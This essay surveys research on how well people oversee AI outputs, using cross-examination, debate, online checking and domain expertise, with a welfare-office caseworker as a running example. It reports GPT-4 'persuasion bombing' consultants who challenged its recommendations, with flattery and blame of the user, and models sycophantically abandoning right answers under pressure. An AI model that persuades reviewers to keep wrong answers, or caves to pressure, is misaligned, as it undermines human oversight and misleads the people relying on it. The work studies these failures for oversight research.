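Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, measured how well people judge a model's answers by talking to it. They work on scalable oversight, the study of how people could check AI systems more capable than themselves. In Study 1, 192 people from an online recruitment platform each received four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly.

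Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then questioned the model as they liked, typically for about seven minutes, and estimated the probabilities again. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. They learned from the instructions to cross-examine it by asking for specific facts, posing each answer as a separate true-or-false question, and resetting the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

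Before the conversation, participants were right 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Afterwards, they were right 71% of the time (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). They would have scored 75% by copying the model's first answer. Half of them knew they could earn a £6 bonus for effective questioning, but this made no significant difference.

The conversations gave participants some information. On average, the odds they gave the model's first answer grew about 4.5-fold when it was right. When it was wrong, the odds should have fallen, but they grew about 2.2-fold.

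Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. The overall score of 71% implies that participants ended up without the right answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, including any on which they remained undecided. Questioning the model therefore lost them more right answers than it gained.

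Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which participants did better than the model's first answer. In 20 of them, the model simply supported the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 had little to do with skilful questioning: six participants learned nothing useful, four seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one consulted an outside source and one already knew the answer. Cross-examination worked in the remaining 40, or about one in five of the model's wrong answers. In these, participants drew out contradictions that made them distrust the model, or worked out the answer by combining what they learned from several lines of questioning.

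Looking for contradictions makes sense if a model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong. It fails when the model's false claims are consistent, and the researchers warn that more advanced models may be better at keeping them so. They also tested whether GPT-3.5 could improve by imitating each participant's strategy on 72 new questions. With the best strategy, which involved unusually long exchanges, it scored 84.9% instead of 75%. The researchers think the length mostly gave the model more steps to correct itself. Since this was the best of 192 attempts, luck may also have helped.

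### Seeing the case for both answers

Before the conversation, half of the participants in Study 1 also saw two arguments the model had written for opposite answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the planned analysis found no significant overall benefit. However, these participants moved less towards the model's first answer, and their odds on it grew about threefold instead of fivefold. They were also right more often when that answer was wrong, without a matching loss in accuracy when it was right.

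This is the most encouraging result in the study, although the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance. One likely reason is that readers are less impressed by an argument for refusing a claim once they have seen the same model argue fluently for paying it. When the model can argue for either side, its argument is weak evidence of which side is right.

The participants who were given the arguments stated probabilities that matched the results less well than the other group's did. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's high confidence, which suited a model that was right three times out of four. The same confidence would have been a disadvantage with a less accurate model.

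### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in Study 1 could consult only the model, while those in Study 2 could research the questions online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on surgery, Lojban and the two areas of law, for at least $17.50 a question. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model whose answers were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes on research without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

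Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first wave of the study, participants with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers offered a $15 bonus for each right answer and told participants they could stop early if further searching wouldn't help.

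Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. If the research is informative at all, people who know how often it turns up support for wrong answers will sometimes be misled, but on average they will become less confident in wrong answers as they research them. In the formula above, this means that the logarithm of the factor that multiplies the odds has a negative average over wrong answers. Participants must therefore have given supportive findings too much weight.

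In *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote a participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and wrongly concluded that the AI had to be correct. Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong, and these searches often wouldn't have. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

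The researchers attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. They acknowledge that the difficulty of the questions must also have contributed, and expert reviewers might do better. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. These results show that a skilful searcher could find most of the answers, but the group was too small, and recruited too differently from the main one, to show that people are better off without the AI.

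### Why an earlier study looked more hopeful

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who talked to a model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. The questions came from MMLU, which has exam-style questions on many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories that participants had too little time to read in full. Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the model had contributed to the improvement, and Study 1 borrowed its questioning techniques from their participants.

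Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and compared how much questioning preceded right and wrong answers. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference.

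The MMLU pattern suggests a simpler explanation for the success, which is that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, because each can answer questions the other can't, but it doesn't require the person to be able to tell when the model is wrong. The benefit shrinks as the model becomes able to answer everything the reviewer can.

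But the transcripts can't show that questioning did any harm. People presumably ask more about hard questions, and would have got more of those wrong anyway. The explanation also doesn't work for QuALITY, because nobody could already know the plot of an unfamiliar story. Participants could look through parts of the text, so perhaps they checked the model's claims against it, but a count of messages can't confirm that.

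### Challenges that bring more persuasion

A reviewer may also tell the model that it seems to be wrong. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied how the model responds. Walsh describes their work for MIT's business school in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. BCG consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies.

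When consultants asked for justification or pointed out problems, GPT-4 typically defended its recommendation in three escalating stages. It first added supporting statistics and other information. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the recommendation. After further challenges, it combined a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion, then blamed the consultant for not supplying any financial data.

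The published accounts disagree about how many people took part. Walsh gives 72 consultants, while *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, a Harvard Business Review article (Stackpole, 2026), gives 244. Most likely, 244 consultants did the task with GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its output, since Walsh's summary describes the 72 that way. If so, most of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in a way the researchers counted, and the finding concerns the minority who did.

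Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, raises two objections. One is that GPT-4 dates from 2023. Later models may well respond to challenges differently, and a study of one model can't establish how they respond. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of persuasion in everyday conversations with several models, found that the techniques depended much more on the model and the topic than on the user's conversational style. The models most often appealed to logic and evidence, although nobody had asked them to persuade. This suggests that some of the persuasion the consultants encountered was GPT-4's ordinary way of writing rather than a reaction to being challenged.

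Downes's more serious objection is that he doubts the task has a correct answer. He adds that a business student might defend a recommendation to a professor in the same way. Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, so the researchers evidently had a standard in mind. But if the best brand is a matter of judgement, some of what they classified as persuasion may have been a reasonable defence. A good colleague also produces more figures when somebody questions a sound recommendation. To find out how much the figures help a reviewer, researchers would have to challenge a model on many questions with known answers and compare its replies when it was right and when it was wrong.

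### Challenges that make a model drop a right answer

Researchers have done this for the opposite failure, in which a model gives up a right answer because the user disagrees. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on exam questions and questions about safety. Over three turns, a simulated user argued for the right answer if the model had started out wrong, and for a wrong answer if it had started out right.

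In the simplest version, the user just repeated the claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini dropped 78% of their wrong answers on average, but also 32% of their right ones. Seven small models that anyone can download dropped 84% of their wrong answers and 76% of their right ones.

The table shows the formula's results for these rates, assuming that the model is right 75% of the time before the challenge and that there are only two possible answers. A reviewer who disagrees with a wrong answer must therefore be arguing for the right one.

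| Response to a user who repeats the other answer | Share of right first answers | Share of wrong first answers | Chance that the first answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o models keep the first answer | 68% | 22% | 90% |
| GPT-4o models change it | 32% | 78% | 55% |
| Small open models keep the first answer | 24% | 16% | 82% |
| Small open models change it | 76% | 84% | 73% |

When a reviewer persuades one of the small models to change its answer, he learns almost nothing about whether the first answer was right, because the chance that it was falls only from 75% to 73%. Even with the GPT-4o models, the first answer is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong after the model abandons it. If the reviewer overrode the first answer whenever the model changed it, he would correct about 195 decisions in 1,000 but make about 242 correct ones wrong.

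When these models keep an answer under pressure, that is useful evidence that the answer is right. On these figures, a GPT-4o answer that survives three rounds of disagreement is right about 90% of the time. The BCG consultants' experience seems to conflict with this, since GPT-4 kept defending bad recommendations, but the tests differed in many ways. The consultants mostly asked GPT-4 to justify its answers to an open-ended business problem, whereas the simulated user insisted on a particular answer to a question with fixed options. A reviewer can't assume that keeping an answer means the same thing in both settings, or in a newer model than any of these.

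Better arguments didn't make the models' responses more informative. When the simulated user presented evidence for its claim, the GPT-4o models dropped about eight percentage points more of their wrong answers and nine points more of their right ones. With the small models, no kind of argument worked better than repetition. A model may therefore agree with a caseworker that a refusal was a mistake only because he kept pressing it.

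### One adviser or two debaters

If a model can argue for whichever answer it has given, the reviewer might do better to use two models that debate each other. Each defends a different answer and can point out what the other has left out. If one cites the payroll record as proof of a second job, the other has an incentive to mention that the date of birth is different, which a single adviser defending the refusal might never bring up.

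Experiments with human judges have generally favoured debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about stories the judges couldn't read. The debaters had the full text and could quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that judges did 4 to 10 percentage points better with debate than with one adviser.

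The comparison with a single adviser is less favourable to debate than it looks. Michael's advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always believed them would have scored 50%, so judges had to reject some of the advice to reach 74%. A benefit office's model chooses its own answer, and if it is right 75% of the time, a caseworker can score 75% by agreeing with everything, which is a much harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using debate or any similar method outperformed those who consulted a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

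A 2024 experiment by Zachary Kenton and colleagues made this comparison with weaker language models as the judges. Debate had no consistent advantage. It improved the judges' accuracy when the stronger model's preferred answer was wrong and reduced it when that answer was right. An office might accept that trade-off for refusals, where missed errors do the most harm.

The adviser's skill also matters. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with more capable single advisers, even when these argued for the wrong answer, so the judges' accuracy fell. Debate protects against this because a more capable adviser also faces a more capable opponent, but only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can understand it. In the story experiments, judges could rely on direct quotations from the text. If both models in the welfare office are given only a record listing "second job",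 without a date of birth, neither can point out the mismatch.

### Questions that can expose an error

As with explanations, a reply is more useful to the caseworker if he can check it. If he asks "Is this refusal correct?", he gets only another verdict. It is more useful to ask "Which payroll record did you use, and what date of birth is on it?", because he can compare the answer with the record.

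The instructions in Study 1 include similar advice to pick out individual facts and ask about them separately, because a model tends to do better on simple factual questions than on complex ones and a long explanation can be deceptive. Some people in earlier studies asked for facts and definitions before asking for an overall answer, so that a false answer wouldn't influence how they understood the question.

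Those individual questions work better in a new session that doesn't contain the model's earlier answer, because a model that has made a mistake often makes its later replies in the same conversation fit that mistake. The caseworker can ask "What does this file show about the claimant's income?" without mentioning the refusal or his doubts about it, so that the model can't tailor its reply to either. He can also leave out the possible answers, or ask about each of them in a separate session.

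If the sessions disagree, at least one of the answers is wrong and he needs to look further. He learns less when they agree, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Five sessions that all read the same wrongly matched payroll record will probably all report a second job. Using fresh sessions has not been proven to make reviewers more accurate overall. Participants in Study 1 knew all of these techniques and still did worse than if they had copied the model.

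Tests outside the conversation matter most. If a programmer wants to know whether a model's code can handle an empty file, running the code on one is more reliable than asking the model. Recchia and colleagues cite research by Sinha and others which found that language models often struggle to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they can write a correct one. Walsh reports the advice to check facts outside the chat and to have separate AI systems criticise the model's output. However, a second system may share the first one's blind spots.

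Leaving the conversation isn't enough by itself, as the freelancers in Study 2 found. Before looking anything up, the caseworker should work out what he would expect to find if the refusal were wrong. If another woman holds the second job, the dates of birth will probably differ, and the employer will have a different address for her. Either check could overturn the refusal. Confirming that the bakery exists wouldn't help, because it would exist whether or not the claimant worked there.

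## How much depends on the reviewer's expertise

The caseworker has to know what would show that a refusal is wrong before he can look for it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that prior knowledge may also explain why questioning a model once seemed to work. A reviewer can know about the field, the particular case or how this system fails, and each kind of knowledge can reveal errors that the other two would not.

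### Three kinds of knowledge

**Knowledge of the field**, or domain expertise, includes practised skill as well as facts. Suppose the system refuses a claim because it counts a disability allowance as income, although the benefit rules exempt that allowance. The figures in the file are accurate and the software runs as designed, so only someone who knows about the exemption will see that the refusal is wrong.

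**Knowledge of the case** is information about the individual claimant. Suppose an employer enters the wrong woman in its payroll, creating a record of a second job under the claimant's name and date of birth. A specialist in benefit law would find nothing wrong with the refusal, but a caseworker who knows the claimant spent that month in hospital would have a ground for contesting it.

A reviewer with **knowledge of how the system fails** can tell which outputs to doubt. Suppose the system enters an income of zero whenever its query to the payroll database fails. Many claimants have no income, so an award based on that zero looks right to a specialist, and the caseworker may know nothing about this claimant's earnings. A reviewer who knows about the failed queries would check the payroll record before trusting the zero. A similar fault produced the wrong scores in Allegheny County.

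One kind of knowledge can sometimes make up for the lack of another. The hotline workers didn't need to know about the fault because they had the phone calls. But just hiring a better-qualified specialist doesn't help an office guard against errors like the payroll mix-up or the false zero.

### When checking is easier than solving

A reviewer doesn't have to be able to do the machine's work if there is an easier way to check the result. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 can take about two dozen trial divisions, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

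Some office work allows similar checks. A caseworker with no training in accounting can check the total of a column of payments. A clerk who couldn't have written a legal argument can check whether the judgment it cites exists. Someone who can't program can run a program and see whether it crashes. A non-expert can oversee a system in these respects even if it is far better than any human at producing the output.

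Such checks are better at exposing errors than at ruling them out. The column may add up correctly and still include a payment that doesn't belong there, and a genuine judgment may have been overturned since. If a software test is correct, failing it reveals a defect, but passing it doesn't show what the program does in situations the test doesn't cover. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe research in which even experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's parts), an assumption that can lead a programmer to miss a hidden defect.

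Checking a diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making one, because no single calculation can confirm it. If a program attributes a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle, the reviewer has to ask what else could cause the pain, which findings would distinguish the possible causes and whether anyone has looked for them. A doctor making the diagnosis asks the same questions. Waiting for the outcome is a poor substitute, because some patients recover despite a wrong diagnosis, and if the pain comes from the heart, the mistake may be discovered too late to help the patient.

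A strategy is harder still to check. If a welfare office follows a plan to close its smaller branches, nobody will see what would have happened if they had stayed open. The plan's worst flaw may also be that it leaves out a better option, which a reviewer will notice only if he can think of that option himself.

A layperson can still check parts of a diagnosis, such as whether the blood result it quotes matches the patient's file. But if only a share q of wrong outputs contain an error he can find this way, his hit rate can't exceed q. Suppose 30% of a program's wrong diagnoses rest on a misquoted record. A layperson who checks every quotation perfectly will catch those and approve the other 70%, perhaps with more confidence than before, because everything he checked was right.

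### Readers with different experience and the same wrong advice

Mammograms are a good test of domain expertise because a radiologist can't verify a rating with a quick calculation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared three levels of experience in their experiment with planted wrong ratings. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a 2023 Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, which adds that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job.

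| Experience | Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the system's advice is right, the three groups perform almost equally well. A hospital that watched its radiologists only while the system was working well would conclude that experience hardly matters. The difference would barely show in overall accuracy either. When the advice is wrong, the most experienced readers are 26 points more accurate than the least experienced, but if the system errs in 2% of cases, that advantage adds only half a point to their average.

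The moderately experienced readers did only five points better than the beginners when the advice was wrong, so a few years of practice may do little to help readers resist wrong advice. But beginners followed the system more than either of the other groups did when it suggested too high a category. Dratsch told RSNA he was surprised that even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half of the time when the advice was wrong. That group had only five people, so its exact figure is uncertain. The study also compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well each group would have done without any.

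*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that does include that baseline. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, both with and without an AI's markings, some of which were false alarms. Without the AI, beginners correctly rated the false-alarm scans as normal 63% of the time, moderately experienced readers 60% and very experienced readers 63%. With the false alarms shown, the rate fell to 23% for beginners and 47% for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

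On these scans, the experts did no better than the beginners when working alone, but they were much better at ignoring a false alarm. A hospital that chose its reviewers by testing them without the AI would not have seen this difference. Each percentage comes from just 30 ratings, so it could be partly luck that the experts seemed unaffected. A false alarm may also be easier to dismiss than a wrong mammogram category, because it marks one spot that an expert can examine.

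When a system wrongly gives the all-clear, it marks no spot for the reviewer to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. The readers also looked at those images less. These figures don't separate readers by experience, but knowing what a tumour looks like can't help a radiologist who hasn't looked at the right part of the image.

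Expertise can also be narrower than a job title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues report that expert users are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task lies slightly outside what they know, such as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer may recognise a poor design but miss a mistake that a daily user of the language would see.

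Domain expertise helps a reviewer correct errors as well as notice them. In the study by Xu and colleagues, laypeople who rejected a language model's wrong suggestions found the right answer less than a third of the time. A benefit specialist who sees that an award is wrong can usually work out the correct amount. But experts may gain less from good advice. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which an AI detection aid helped inexperienced doctors but made no significant difference to experienced ones. The researchers suggest that some of the experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use it effectively.

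### Knowing about AI in general

Many organisations try to improve review by teaching staff about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how such knowledge affects deference. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants then usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

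Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' familiarity with AI, their experience of it and their answers to two quiz questions into a single index. Among people advised by the AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% for people with some background and 16% at the top. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

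These rates combine right and wrong recommendations, so they show how much people deferred but not whether deferring was a mistake. The estimate for the best-informed people is also uncertain, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did separate right from wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds they could not, because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden.

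When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of rounds and the comparison group in 18%. The cadets knew more about AI, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the comparison group 52%, which is close to chance. Many participants evidently couldn't make the check, even though it seemed easy.

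After the researchers adjusted for other differences, neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The two groups also did the task three years apart.

The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice as often as the comparison group did, in about 45% of rounds. That comparison is hard to interpret. It covers about as many rounds as those in which cadets received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with them. A cadet who was already right and kept his answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

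Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser would be sensible in most workplaces, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to accuracy. Nobody told the participants which aircraft the AI tended to confuse, so both experiments tested general knowledge of AI rather than knowledge of how a particular system fails.

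### How reviewers lose expertise or never acquire it

An office that employs experts today may not have them in ten years. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what is going on. When the system fails, they are poorly prepared to take over.

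Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents in a position paper, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, users have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge of the subject. They lose track of what the agent is doing and rely on shortcuts, such as judging a plan by how fluent it sounds. The researchers also suggest that if developers use people's approvals to train the next version, and tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, the system could learn to produce more of it. Its errors would then become harder to notice as reviewers' skills declined.

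Some of their evidence comes from developers' own accounts of struggling to stay attentive, and some from people who used AI for their own work and weren't reviewing it for anyone. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow reviewers over time could show whether people adapt.

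People who start out with the machine may never acquire the skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. It questions how long such a lawyer would keep the intuition for noticing a strategic omission, which usually comes from having drafted hundreds of contracts. A trainee who had never drafted one would not have developed that intuition. Similarly, a new caseworker who has only reviewed the system's decisions has no habit of working through a claim himself.

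The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection aid in late 2021, which then switched on automatically only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the aid was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

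Before the aid was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors found no adenoma in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

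The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study also had no comparison centre that never introduced the AI, so any other change at the clinics that winter could have contributed. And the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention on days when the AI was off.

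Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori later described the study as hypothesis-generating. They also pointed out that trials of the AI could overstate its benefit. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points compared with doctors working without it. If using the AI on other days had lowered those doctors' unaided detection rate by six points, the improvement over their original rate would be only about two points.

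Mori also took part in the Norwegian trial, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after it was taken away. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the share of patients found to have at least one polyp of 5 mm or more rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid and was 36.3% after the aid was taken away. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the aid and 27.2% after. In neither group did the share differ significantly between the first phase and the last.

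Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with Poland to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss of skill may be temporary. A temporary decline would also fit a lapse of attention. But the two results don't strictly conflict, because the data for the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds, and the Polish estimate of a loss ranges from 11% to 47%. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, so perhaps they never came to depend on it.

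The Norwegian trial lasted more than three years, so the inexperienced doctors had time to improve through practice, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. Pedersen and colleagues make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline after the clinic introduced it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its result "a reassuring signal".

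### Whether review suffers when skills shift

Doctors may get worse at working alone without getting worse at overseeing the machine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting them less and can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and choosing the next step. They compare this to what happened with calculators and autopilot. They think the shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

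A drop in unaided detection could be harmless. The Polish study measured what doctors found without the AI, but an overseer has to catch the AI's mistakes while it is running. A caseworker who can no longer calculate a benefit by hand in ten minutes may still notice that an award is ten times too high.

But the letter also says the Polish study shows that reallocation is already happening. The study found that doctors detected fewer adenomas, and it didn't measure whether they had become better at anything else. Doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas per examination before and after, which would fit the idea that they missed only less dangerous growths. However, there were only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, too few to rule out a substantial change in either direction.

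In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite contrary evidence. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, doctors with AI assistance moved their eyes over a shorter distance and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that the doctors were waiting for the machine's markings instead of searching systematically. If so, the doctors didn't use the attention that the AI freed up to search more widely. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry most about trainees, who may never learn the search patterns of the best doctors, and they note that current aids don't warn doctors who have left part of the bowel unexamined.

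Both letters recommend regular work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately, so that a decline in either is visible. A welfare office could similarly have each caseworker decide one file in twenty without AI. This would exercise their knowledge of the rules but teach them little about how the system fails, which they learn from seeing its mistakes.

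### When the machine outperforms every expert

If a system is much better than every available reviewer at the task under review, the reviewers have no advantage for practice to preserve. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, experts with doctorates score roughly 65%, according to the World Economic Forum article. GPT-4 scored 39% in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, and exam questions leave out much of what a scientist does.

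An expert who always trusted himself over this machine would bring its accuracy down to his own, like the doctor who overrides DocBot at every disagreement. If he overrode it more selectively, caught 60% of its errors and corrected 80% of those, he would still do more harm than good if he wrongly overrode more than about 3% of its correct answers. In most cases, his disagreement would therefore be better evidence that he was wrong than that the machine was. He could still reject answers that failed an easy check, such as two numbers that didn't multiply to the right product.

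The reviewer could also contest the facts. Even a system that draws perfect conclusions from a payroll record will refuse the wrong woman's claim if the employer entered the wrong name. The machine may also be better than people at cross-checking databases, but the claimant can report facts that no database contains, such as a hospital stay that month. Somebody has to ask her and treat her answer as reason enough to reopen the decision.

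A reviewer can also challenge the system's aim. Suppose a system recommends the cancer treatment with the longest expected survival, and its prediction is better than any doctor's. The patient may prefer a shorter life with fewer months in hospital. Her doctor can then reject the recommendation without claiming to know more about the tumour than the system does, because the system correctly identified the treatment with the longest expected survival, but the patient has a different priority.

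People can also agree on the facts, the prediction and the aim of paying those who are entitled, and still disagree about which mistakes are worse. Suppose the machine estimates, as accurately as anyone could, that a claimant has a 30% chance of being entitled to a benefit. Let p be that chance, A the harm of a wrongful refusal and B the harm of a wrongful award. The office does less expected harm by paying if:

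p·A > (1 − p)·B, which means p > B/(A + B)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the office should pay only when p is above 50%, so it should refuse this claim. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold falls to about 9%, and the office should grant the claim. A more accurate prediction could not settle which weights are right.

Domain expertise still matters in these disputes. A caseworker who doesn't know that the rules make an exception for people in hospital won't ask the claimant whether she was in one. A patient can't object to the aim of a treatment plan if nobody has told her that it would lengthen her life but give her fewer months at home. If only the system that made the plan can explain the alternatives, she depends on it to show her what she could object to.

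The caseworker shouldn't apply his own weights to individual files. If every caseworker did, two identical claimants could get different decisions depending on who handled their files. He has to take his objection to whoever sets the threshold.

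## Testing whether a reviewer, or a machine, is competent

A welfare office that wants experts to check its refusals still has to find out whether a particular caseworker can catch a wrong one. Most of what it knows about him is indirect, such as his job title, a training certificate and his own belief that he checks carefully. Such evidence has some value. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, reports that 59 new readers of British breast-screening mammograms detected 72% of the cancers in a set of test cases, while 726 more experienced readers detected 86%. But experience predicted skill only on average, and Chen could measure the difference only because both groups had read cases with known answers. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all been trained to evaluate a language model's answers, and many still accepted wrong ones.

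A model's confident tone, like a reviewer's certificate, may or may not reflect competence. We can find out by counting how often the model or reviewer is right on cases whose correct answer is known.

### Programmers who were sure of faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each piece of work had to pass an automatic check before they handed it over, and they knew the check covered only basic functions.

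The agent's code was correct on two of the tasks. On another two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the check. On the remaining two it failed the check, and a comment explained what was wrong. One silent defect was in a program that added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a total above zero.

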